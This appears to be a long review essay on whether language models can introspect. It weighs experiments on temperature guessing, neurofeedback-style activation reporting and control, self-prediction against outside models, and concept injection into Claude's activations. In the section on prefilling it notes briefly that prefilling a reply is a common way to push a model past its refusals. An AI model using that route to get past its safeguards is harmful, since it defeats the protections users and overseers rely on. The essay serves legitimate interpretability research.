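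In a second study, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at the lowest and highest temperatures (up to 0.5, and 1.5 or above) and compared the writer's own verdict with two others. One came from the same model in a fresh conversation, where the prompt quoted the sentence and described the original request. The other came from different models given that same prompt. If the writer had relied on its own scores for the words, it should have been the most accurate, since those scores change when the sentence follows a different text. But it was no more accurate than the other models, and neither the writers nor the outside judges did better than chance.

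This last detail weakens the comparison, because a task that everyone fails can't reveal whether one participant had better information. The factual and crazy prompts were designed to mislead anyone who judged by style, and they seem to have misled writers and outsiders alike. The writer was also asked to judge "given the sentence you wrote", which encourages judging by style. The two studies are good evidence that these models guessed their temperature as a reader would. They are weaker evidence about whether a model could learn to use its own scores, for instance if researchers trained it on the task.

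### Guessing one's own "brain activity"

Temperature is also an unusual target for introspection because it lies outside the network. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked models about their activations instead. They borrowed the method from neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their own brain activity. For example, someone who fears spiders looks at pictures of them while a screen shows a score computed from her brain activity. She tries to lower the score with whatever mental strategy works, such as imagining that the spiders are lovely.

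In the version for language models, the model receives a series of sentences that describe actions, some moral and some immoral, each with a label of 0 or 1. To compute a label, Ji-An and colleagues averaged the model's activations at one layer over all the tokens of the sentence. This gave a vector h̄, which they compared with a chosen direction w:

a = w·h̄, and the label is 1 if a > θ, otherwise 0

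The threshold θ is the median, so about half the sentences get each label. The prompt describes the label only as a score of "the activation of your brain". After many examples, the model has to predict the label of a new sentence.

For one set of labels, w came from a probe for moral acceptability. For others, Ji-An and colleagues used principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them from sentence to sentence. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, did best with the morality direction, fairly well with the top-ranked components, and worse with lower-ranked ones. Its accuracy grew with the number of examples but stayed well below that of a simple classifier with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activity, which they call a "metacognitive space".

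A more ordinary explanation is that the model learned to label sentences. If kind actions keep getting a 1 and cruel ones a 0, anyone can predict the next label from the text alone. Ji-An and colleagues write that they don't claim to have found abilities beyond those models show when learning other tasks from examples. They say the advantage of neurofeedback is that researchers can specify exactly which internal pattern the model should report, but that doesn't ensure that the model uses the pattern to produce its report.

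### Taking the clues away

Singh and colleagues repeated the morality experiment but shuffled the moral labels among the sentences before training the probe. The resulting probe still defines a direction, and the model's activations still determine a label for every sentence, so a model able to read its activations along that direction could in principle predict the labels perfectly. However, the labels no longer correspond to anything obvious in the sentences' meaning. Accuracy dropped from well above chance to about what a model would get by always giving the more common label. A larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family did no better.

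For the principal components, Singh and colleagues compared the model with a probe that could not introspect. They trained the probe on the token vectors from before the first layer, which contain information about the words in the sentence but none about how the network processes them. With the same number of examples, this input-only probe predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. So although the labels came from the model's activations, the words of the sentence were enough to predict them.

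The input-only probe shows that success on the original task is no evidence of privileged access. The shuffled labels go a little further, because the model had a chance to show such access and failed. But they define an arbitrary direction that probably plays no role in the network's computation. A woman who knows directly that she is hungry would also struggle to learn, from a few hundred examples, to report some random weighted sum of the activity of her neurons. So the drop in accuracy shows that success in the original experiment depended on the meaning of the sentences, but it doesn't show whether the model has access to states that do play a role in its computation.

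### Paris or New York?

One state that does matter is how strongly a model leans towards each of two conflicting answers. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, created such conflicts by giving models a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asking about it. They attributed some false claims to the Encyclopedia Britannica and others to an anonymous Reddit post. The model could reason at length before answering.

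To measure how dominant "Paris" is during this reasoning, the researchers take an activation vector from one layer and one token position. They run the model separately on the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about x", with this vector in place of the one for "x". If the model goes on to mention Paris in any of several attempts, the vector scores 1, and otherwise 0. The belief dominance of an answer b over a stretch of reasoning g is the average of these scores ψ over all positions i and layers ℓ:

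BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_i^ℓ, b)

Here |g| is the number of positions and L is the number of layers. In this work, "belief" means a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model treats it as true.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then sorted the values into low, medium and high, and tested whether models could predict the level. Each model saw 30 questions with their levels and had to give the level for other questions without answering them. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Llama and Google's Gemma were right between 42% and 54% of the time, and their mistakes tended to be on borderline cases.

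Singh and colleagues again responded with input-only probes. One received only the subject of the question and the false answer, such as "France" and "New York", and another received only the true and false answers. Neither input included any sign that the prompt contained a false claim.

| Whose belief dominance | Model's own prediction | Probe: subject and false answer | Probe: true and false answers |
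|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gemma, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The probes did at least as well as the models in every row. On a test set with equal numbers of low, medium and high cases, Llama's accuracy for the false answer fell to 0.39, while the probes scored 0.51 and 0.54. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes pick up something as simple as how common a name is, because models recall facts about well-known things better and are harder to talk out of them.

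Singh and colleagues trained their probes on about 450 questions, while the models had only 30 examples to learn from, so the probes don't show that an outsider given the same 30 examples would have matched the models. But they do show that two names contain enough information to reach this accuracy, so the accuracy alone can't establish that a model consulted its own state.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues have a better argument, which these probes don't weaken. They also asked each model to predict the levels computed from the other model's activations, and looked only at questions where the two models' levels differed. Llama and Gemma each predicted their own levels better than the other's. A cue that works equally well for both models, such as the fame of a city, would not produce this pattern.

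It might arise from differences in what the two models have learned. Llama may have learned a fact well that Gemma has barely learned. This could make the true answer dominant in Llama's reasoning and also lead Llama to predict a high level. Llama would then have information about itself that Gemma lacked. But it could have got this information by considering the question about France, in the way Byrne thinks people learn what they believe, without representing its own activations.

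In another test, the researchers kept the text constant and added an activation vector for the false answer while Gemma was making its prediction. The share of "high" predictions for that answer rose from 17% to 47%, and the share of "low" ones fell from 54% to 20%. Adding a vector for an unrelated answer changed little. Singh and colleagues reply that Gemma may be computing its prediction from the names in the question, so strengthening one of those names would change the result. The small effect of the unrelated vector is consistent with this explanation, since that vector would not affect the relevant names. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also accept that only an analysis of the mechanism could confirm that Gemma was monitoring itself.

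### One sentence, fifty times

Neurofeedback is mainly a way of learning to control brain activity, and Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether models can control their activations. After the examples, they told the model to imitate one of the labels and measured whether its activations moved in the direction matching that label. The effect was much larger when the model wrote its own sentence than when the researchers supplied one, as one would expect if the model was choosing its words to suit the label. A model that has seen kind sentences labeled 1 can write another kind sentence, which will shift its activations accordingly.

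Aoki and colleagues point out that even when researchers supply the sentence, the model can infer from the examples what sort of sentence to write. It may plan something kind, and that plan may affect the activations even though the researchers have substituted other words. Control over a supplied sentence may therefore be less impressive than it looks, even though the model can't choose the words.

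They therefore removed the examples. In their experiment, published in September 2026, the model plays a 50-turn game in which it must output the same sentence every turn and get the highest score it can. After each turn it receives a number from 0 to 100. In one condition, the number is a probe's estimate, based on the model's activations, of the probability that the sentence is positive (or morally acceptable, or true, depending on the dataset). In another it is 100 minus that estimate, and in a third it is random. Someone reading the conversation would see only a repeated sentence and a list of numbers, and could not work out what the numbers measured. A model that can control its activations should make them more "positive" in the first condition than in the second.

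Aoki and colleagues ran 120 statistical tests, covering four open models, three datasets, five layers, and two outcomes (the probe's output and the model's own verdict on the sentence). They found a significant difference in the predicted direction in 45 of them. All the effects were small, below 0.5 on the standard scales, which for the probe's output means less than half a standard deviation. The significant results were unevenly spread across models, with 19 from Qwen3-8B and only 6 from the larger Qwen3-32B. When the researchers told the models that the score came from a probe on their activations, the number of significant results fell to 38.

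Forty-five successes are far more than luck would produce, but the cause may not have been control. The tests looked only for effects in the predicted direction, yet in at least 11 of the 60 tests on the probe's output, the difference was just as clear in the opposite direction. More than half of the successes came from the sentiment dataset, where the activations drifted towards "positive" in every condition, even with random scores. This drift earns the model high scores in the first condition and low scores in the second. A long run of high scores could make the activations more positive than a long run of low scores, without the model trying to control them.

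Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) addressed much of this problem in October, in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They used 42 scores, most chosen to have no obvious connection to a sentence's meaning, such as how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. They told the model to raise or lower the score, and compared the results with sessions in which the scores were random. On their scale, 100 points separate the lowest and highest 1% of ordinary sentences.

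Baldelli and colleagues first let models write freely. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11, while three other models had barely moved theirs. Each model also wrote sentences for the others, with scores computed from the other model's activations. Gemma and Qwen moved those scores by similar amounts, so the changes in their own scores don't by themselves show self-control. Both models were good at working out from the feedback which sentences scored well, and it made no detectable difference whether the activations were theirs.

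Then the researchers fixed the sentence for 30 turns and inserted it themselves, so the model generated nothing. Seven of ten models showed no control. In the other three, the scores under "raise" and "lower" ended up slightly apart, by 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. Choice of words can't explain these differences. Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently depending on whether it is trying to raise or lower a score. But the effect in the two Qwen models appeared within a few turns, lasted, and remained after averaging over all 42 scores.

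This is the best evidence from neurofeedback that a model can act on its own activations, though the effect is tiny. Nobody knows how the numbers in the conversation altered the processing of the sentence. The effect is also not a self-report, and a model could have this sort of control without being able to say anything about what it was doing.

### What a test has to rule out

Before researchers credit a model with privileged access, they need to know how well an observer could do with the text alone. Suppose a model predicts a label correctly 80% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If a probe that sees only the words also reaches 80%, introspection isn't needed to explain the extra 30 points. The observer should have the same text as the model, including anything the model has written, and as many labelled examples. It should also be as good at the task, which is why Baldelli and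 colleagues accounted for each writer's skill.

The other way to exclude the text as the source of a self-report is to hold the text constant while the internal state changes, as Aoki and colleagues did. This test is stricter, but it can be too strict to detect the ability in question. They suggest that success in their game would be sufficient evidence that a model can control its activations through privileged access, but say that failure does not rule the ability out. Singh and colleagues likewise say that their probes do not show that every version of these tasks must fail.

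Showing that the text was enough to arrive at the self-report doesn't show that the model used the text. Suppose a woman says at noon that she is hungry, and a colleague who has only looked at the clock guesses the same. His correct guess doesn't mean that she based her answer on the clock too. To find out, one would have to ask her when the time was a poor guide to her hunger, such as at noon after a late breakfast, or at ten on a day when she had skipped breakfast.

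Song and colleagues asked for a crazy sentence at a low temperature, and the models judged the temperature by the sentence's style. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels, the models' success disappeared. But a model has little reason to keep track of either target, since the first was a setting outside the network and the second an arbitrary direction inside it. The belief-dominance task targeted a state that affects the model's answers, and the cases in which Llama and Gemma differed gave some sign of private information. A model's own future answers are another target of this kind, and researchers can easily compare its predictions of them with those of a well-informed outsider.

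## Does a model predict itself better than an outside model can?

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and it answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researcher asks it what the second letter of its answer to that question would be. If it says "o", it has correctly predicted its own behaviour. In 2024, Binder and colleagues used thousands of such questions to test whether models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

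The models had to give only the second letter of their answer because they could have given the full answer by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and answering the question. Giving the letter required a model to arrive at "Togo" and then identify its second letter. The models also had to respond without written reasoning, since otherwise they could have written "Togo" and read off the letter.

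### Two predictors with the same evidence

A correct "o" shows little by itself, because another model might also have guessed Togo. Binder and colleagues therefore compared two predictors that had learned from the same examples. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target, the experiment went like this:

1. They recorded Llama's answers to questions from six datasets, such as lists of countries and unfinished Wikipedia sentences. They turned each answer into a question about one of its properties, for example its second letter, or whether it favoured the more profitable option.
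2. They fine-tuned Llama on about 30,000 of these questions, which produced M1.
3. Since this training had slightly changed Llama's behaviour, they recorded M1's answers afresh.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict M1, using the same number and mix of examples. This was M2.
5. Both models predicted M1's behaviour on six other datasets, which included lists of animals and sentences from stories.

If M1 knew about itself only from the training examples, M2 should have predicted M1 equally well. Binder and colleagues also swapped the models' roles, because a difference in general ability could not explain a self-prediction advantage in both directions.

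| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of another model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3% | 0.8 points lower |

The training greatly improved self-prediction. Before it, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 32.6% accuracy, roughly what it would have scored by always guessing its most common answer.

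More training examples would probably not have let the outside models catch up. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. The wording of the training questions also made little difference. The questions addressed M2 as "you" while asking about another model, but when the researchers reworded them to refer to "another model", GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 only rose from 34.9% to 35.7%.

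The best evidence that M1 used information from outside its training examples is the accuracy of its probabilities. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they did not show how often the model said "bear". But when Llama predicted itself on the animal lists, its probabilities were off by 8.7 on average, against 21.3 for the outside model. Llama's improvement was smaller on other properties.

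### Changing the target

M1, the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself, might still have memorised a general description of its own habits. To test this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned M1 on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using no questions about the model itself. The training also changed its answers to other questions, and the researchers asked it to predict its behaviour on those. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. When it had to predict whether its choice would fit a particular ethical stance, the figures were 76% and 24%.

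A memorised description would have continued to fit the old behaviour. *Introspective Coupling*, a 2026 follow-up, examined when a model's account of itself keeps up with such changes by training Qwen3-8B to explain its answers to multiple-choice questions that contained hints. The model's behaviour changed a great deal during training. Its explanations followed its current behaviour as long as at least 70% of the training labels were right about that behaviour. With 60% or fewer correct labels, the explanations matched neither its current nor its original behaviour.

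### Working out the answer without giving it

Binder and colleagues suspect that M1 uses self-simulation. When M1 is asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones. They inferred this from behaviour and did not trace the computation.

Self-simulation would explain where the method fails. GPT-4o predicted the first word of its answers 61.6% of the time, but the second only 15.1% and the third 8.6%. Most of the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of their response, the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their film review would be positive. One forward pass may be enough to compute the next word and a fact about its spelling, but not a whole story. Computing both the word and the fact may also have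 been too much for GPT-3.5.

The skill also transferred poorly. On a broader test of models' knowledge of themselves and their situation, the trained models improved only on a task that resembled their training. In the preprint by Binder and colleagues, Llama learned to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Its accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on the same data, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy, so an outside model could learn this about Llama just as well.

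Self-simulation is privileged access in the sense most AI researchers use, though it is not introspection by the strict standard of Singh and colleagues. A quiz contestant can find out how she would answer a question by answering it in her head, but a rival who does the same finds out how *he* would answer. Lindsey similarly thinks that a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but that these experiments don't show explicit awareness of its own processing. Comșa and Shanahan are more permissive and include simulating one's likely future actions among the processes that could count as introspection.

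The result is less obvious under Song and colleagues' definition, which takes account of how much computation each method needs. A researcher who wants to know the second letter of M1's answer can ask M1 the original question. This takes about as much computation as asking M1 for a prediction, and at temperature zero it should almost always give the right letter. If outsiders may run the model, self-simulation therefore gives M1 no advantage. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use.

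Self-simulation seems best described as privileged access without introspection. It gives M1 a better way to predict its answer than an outsider with only records of its behaviour has, but it does not reveal how M1 reached that answer.

### The trouble with near-twins

M1's advantage may also depend on which model it is compared with. Suppose M1 predicts its own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. It works out each answer correctly but then flips one in five at random, so it gets 80 right. Two other models predict M1's answers by working out their own, and they also flip one in five. Before any flips, one model's answers match M1's on 98 questions and the other's match on 70.

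| Predictor | Agreement with M1 | Calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 100% | 1.00 × 0.8 | 80% |
| Near-twin | 98% | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 | 79% |
| Stranger | 70% | 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 | 62% |

The second term covers questions on which the predictor's own answer differs from M1's, but the predictor gets its own answer wrong in a way that happens to match M1's. M1 beats the stranger by 18 points, about as much as Llama beat GPT-4o, but it beats the near-twin by only 1 point. Researchers who tested only the stranger might conclude that M1 has knowledge no outsider could have, when any sufficiently similar model would predict M1 almost as well.

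To address this problem, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

The first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The researchers measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

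Δ_direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and computed a second preference, Δ_meta, from the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its Δ_meta should match its own Δ_direct more closely than it matches that of another model, even a very similar one.

On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of its near-twins or of other models in its family. Only the match with unrelated models was significantly worse, with correlations about 0.03 lower. After Song, Mahowald and Hu adjusted for how similar the models' probabilities were, a model's replies matched its own probabilities slightly less well than its similarity to itself predicted. In a second experiment, models judged which of two words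 better continued a text. The pattern was the same across 4,000 items, which ranged from Wikipedia sentences to random strings of words.

This is good evidence against a channel that gives a model information about itself beyond what a very similar model could supply. It is weaker evidence against self-simulation. In the example above, M1 consults its own answer every time, yet the predictors' accuracy rises linearly with their agreement with M1, so a statistical test for an extra advantage from being the same model would find none. A similar model's success at predicting M1 therefore doesn't show that M1 lacks access to its own answers.

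The stronger evidence against self-access is that the correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The models' answers to questions about grammar had little to do with the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. But the questions were about English and did not ask which sentence the model was more likely to produce, so a model could have access to its probabilities and reasonably ignore them.

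Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that Binder and colleagues got a different result because they fine-tuned their models and did not control for similarity. But M2 had 30,000 examples from which to learn how M1 differed from it, unlike the stranger in the example. M2 still predicted M1 less accurately than M1 predicted itself, which suggests that a record of M1's behaviour can't replace a network like M1's. A near-twin trained on the same record might do about as well as M1, but Binder and colleagues did not test one.

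### An advantage without training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, also tested models without training them to predict themselves, but found an advantage. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. A model has to

- predict a particular word of its answer, such as the third;
- predict what it will decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step;
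- identify which of several similarly worded prompts led to one of its responses; and
- write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of itself then has to guess.

Llama 3.3 70B scored highest on the first two tasks, with 60.4% and 70.3%, but Grok 4.1 Fast was well ahead on the third, with 60.7%. Every model scored above 90% on the clues, so that task hardly distinguishes between them. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

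However, the other models had not been trained on the target's behaviour. Like the stranger in the example, an outsider that knows nothing about the target can do little except assume that the target would respond as it would itself, so similarity alone could produce the result. Naphade and colleagues checked that the models' responses differed from one another, which prevents a shared stock answer from helping every model. But the more the models differ, the more a model should gain from simulating itself, or merely from being similar to itself.

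Their result on ethical dilemmas suggests that GPT-5.2 can predict where its reasoning will lead, not only its next word. They compared three sets of probabilities from the model: its immediate verdict, its prediction of the verdict it would reach after reasoning, and the verdict it actually reached. The prediction, made before any reasoning, was much closer to the reasoned verdict than the immediate verdict was.

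The model may simply have thought harder about the dilemma, though, because it had read in the prompt that a careful, step-by-step answer was coming. An analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, supports this. When asked to predict its later verdict, the model spread its attention more evenly over the text at one layer. Imposing the same attention pattern on an ordinary run reproduced 23.9% of the change in its answer. Naphade and colleagues conjecture that the wider attention makes the model analyze the dilemma more carefully. If so, the model could get closer to its later verdict without using any information about itself.

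In a further experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. Afterwards it was also better at stating what its first or second word would be, although it had never been trained to do this. Nobody could have inferred these words from the questions, but an outsider with the training data could have looked them up.

### Knowing whether an answer will be right

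It is more useful for a model to predict whether its answer will be correct, but the models in Binder and colleagues' early tests mostly failed to beat the baseline at this. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked the preliminary question of whether a model's activations contain information about the correctness of its upcoming answer that another model's activations lack.

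The researchers trained probes on the models' activations instead of asking the models to report anything. They recorded the activations of a model such as Llama-3.1-8B while it read a question, and trained a probe to predict from them whether its answer would be correct. They trained another probe to predict *Llama's* success from the activations of a different model, such as Gemma-2-9B, as it read the same question. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a question Llama answers correctly above one Llama gets wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

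Across all questions, a model's own activations generally predicted its success no better than another model's did. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The models either both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that perfectly predicted Gemma's success would therefore be right about Llama on about 80% of factual questions, even though it contained nothing specific to Llama.

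So they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows the AUC of the probe on the model's own activations minus the AUC of the best probe on another model's activations, averaged over layers. TriviaQA contains factual questions, and MATH contains math problems.

| Model being predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements only | MATH, disagreements only |
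|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

Factual questions showed a small advantage, which was statistically significant for all four models on TriviaQA. It grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, where models seem to retrieve facts. Mathematical problems showed no such advantage. This makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what each model has memorised, while the same equations are hard for every model.

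The test is somewhat unfair to the outside probe. During training, signs that Gemma would succeed usually meant that Llama would too, but on questions where only one model succeeds, they always mean that Llama will fail. Part of the advantage may therefore come from what Gemma's activations reveal about Gemma. Even so, some information about success must be specific to each model, since otherwise these signs would not have misled the probe. As with any probe, though, the model may never use this information itself.

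### Why the results disagree

Whether a model predicts itself better than an outside model can seems to depend mostly on which outside model is used. Naphade and colleagues compared each model with unrelated models that had no information about it, and found an advantage for self-prediction. Song, Mahowald and Hu included nearly identical models in their comparison and found no advantage. An outside model given information about another model can even predict it better than it predicts itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw measurements of their past behaviour and then predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same measurements reached 0.28. The models also predicted themselves no better after reading their own history than after reading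 another model's.

The task matters too. Self-simulation should help when the answer is short and the model can compute it in one pass, as in Binder and colleagues' successful tests. It should help less when the model has to predict a long response, or the effect of changing the prompt, which would require simulating its behaviour both with and without the change.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested predictions of this second kind, about whether an edit to the prompt will change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They repeated Binder and colleagues' design with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each on 23,944 examples about itself and as many about the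 other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other predicted it.

But task length can't explain everything. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used the same two models and found an advantage when the models predicted whether removing a hint would change their own answers. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that training on more varied behaviour may need more examples, because a model must learn how the target generally behaves before it can learn to use any private signal. That first stage would be quick with a single type of hint.

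A model may convey useful information about itself in an open-ended explanation even if it has no advantage on yes-or-no questions about edits. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much models' explanations of their answers helped a separate predictor anticipate their behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than those of models from other families, even stronger ones. Access to their written reasoning may have helped some models, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which produce none. Similarity could also explain the advantage, though, because the comparison was with other families and did not include near-twins.

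Training may be necessary to bring out a model's ability to predict itself, since most of Binder and colleagues' models did not beat the baseline before training. If so, the lack of training could partly explain the null result on grammar, but it can't explain the null result that Karvonen and colleagues found.

The effect of model size is harder to assess. In 2024, GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting itself and larger models had a clearer one, but the 8-billion-parameter models have since produced evidence both for and against an advantage. None of these studies trained a model near the late-2026 frontier to predict itself and compared it with an outside model given equal training. A more capable model might compute more of an answer in a single forward pass, so the sharp drop after the first word may not occur in newer models.

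## Can a model detect a state that was planted in its activations?

Suppose a researcher gives the same prompt to two copies of Claude and adds a vector for "bread" to the activations of one. Someone who has read the prompt can only guess which copy has the vector. A near-twin of Claude would have to guess too, even if it could predict most of Claude's answers by working out its own. So if the copy with the vector reports an unusual thought and the other doesn't, the difference can't come from the prompt.

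Concept injection therefore avoids the problem with the neurofeedback experiments, where one could often predict a sentence's label from its words alone. But this only works if Claude reports the thought before it has written anything from which it could infer the thought.

### How to plant a thought

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words, such as "bread", "dust" and "poetry". The one for bread was

v_bread = h("Tell me about bread.") − (1/100) Σ_w h("Tell me about w.")

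Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, just before the model starts its reply, and w stands for each of 100 other words. The subtraction leaves roughly the part of the vector that is specific to "bread".

In the prompt, Lindsey tells Claude that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and will do so on half of the trials, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. Lindsey adds αv_bread, where α is the strength, to the residual stream at the same layer from just before this question until the end of Claude's answer. A trial counts as a success only if Claude answers coherently, claims to detect a thought and names the right concept, without mentioning the concept before making the claim.

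Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Neither reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. They did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported only 9 out of 100.

The failures show why it matters whether the model reports an injected thought before or after it writes the injected word. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With "amphitheaters", it started to describe its mental state as typical, wrote the word "amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought. By then, a reader could have noticed the word in the text too. Very strong injections overwhelmed the model.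 After one of "dust", it reported a speck of dust as if it could see one.

Even a successful report may be partly made up. Opus 4.1 often added that the thought felt intense or out of place, and Lindsey could not check this. The explanation in the prompt also helped a great deal. When Lindsey simply asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

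### "Did you mean to say that?"

Users can sometimes write the beginning of a chatbot's reply. This is called prefilling, and it is a common way to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Lindsey used it to test whether Claude can tell its own words from words someone else inserted into its reply.

Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but prefilled Claude's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually called it an accident. This requires no private access, since anyone can see that bread has nothing to do with the sentence. In some trials, Lindsey also added a vector representing "bread" to the activations at the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 was then more likely to accept "bread" as intended, and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

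The conversation was the same up to that point, so Claude must have used something other than the text to decide whether it had meant to say "bread". Lindsey didn't get the same effect from vectors for other words, or from adding the bread vector later, at the question about whether Claude had meant it. The effect depended on bread already being active before the word appeared, as it would have been if Claude had been about to say it.

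People in the choice-blindness experiments made a similar mistake when they defended a photograph they hadn't chosen. The experimenters misled them with a photograph that anyone in the room could see, whereas Lindsey misled Claude with evidence that only Claude had. Private evidence about one's own intentions can evidently be as misleading as public evidence.

This experiment worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. The layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here. Claude therefore probably doesn't have a single faculty of introspection for both tasks.

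### Something is odd, and it must be an apple

To succeed in the main experiment, a model must both detect an injection and name the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that these are separate achievements and that only detection reflects introspection. They repeated the experiment with two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and extended the list of concepts to 821.

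| | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen reports an injection | 3.6% (layer 80) | 53.9% (layer 30) |
| Qwen names the concept | 1.3% (layer 80) | 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Llama reports an injection | 4.3% (layer 70) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Llama names the concept | 0.7% (layer 80) | 12.9% (layer 30) |

These rates leave out garbled and irrelevant answers, which were common at high strengths and late layers. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

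When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives it a probability of 97% when simply told to name a word. Llama doesn't favor "apple" when told to name a word, and it is unclear why it also makes this wrong guess so often. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

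Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They argue that if the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should be related to the right answers. This argument is weakened by the grading, because the model that graded the answers was told to accept anything related in meaning, such as "hamburger" for "food". Most near misses would therefore have been marked correct. Still, a model with even a vague idea of the content would hardly say "apple" so often, and three other experiments support their conclusion.

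In one, they changed the model's acknowledgement of the instructions from "Ok." to the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This hint improved naming more than detection at every layer. For Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points in naming and 11.4 in detection. Without an injection, neither model ever reported one after the odd reply, so the models weren't simply reacting to strange text.

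In another experiment, they stopped steering Qwen as soon as it began to answer. It detected injections about as often as before, but it named the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. Wrong guesses such as "apple" appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct names took about 43 words with injections at layer 35. Qwen had often already answered "yes" with its first word. It seems to detect a disturbance first, and then either quickly name a likely word or keep writing until the steering pushes it towards the right one.

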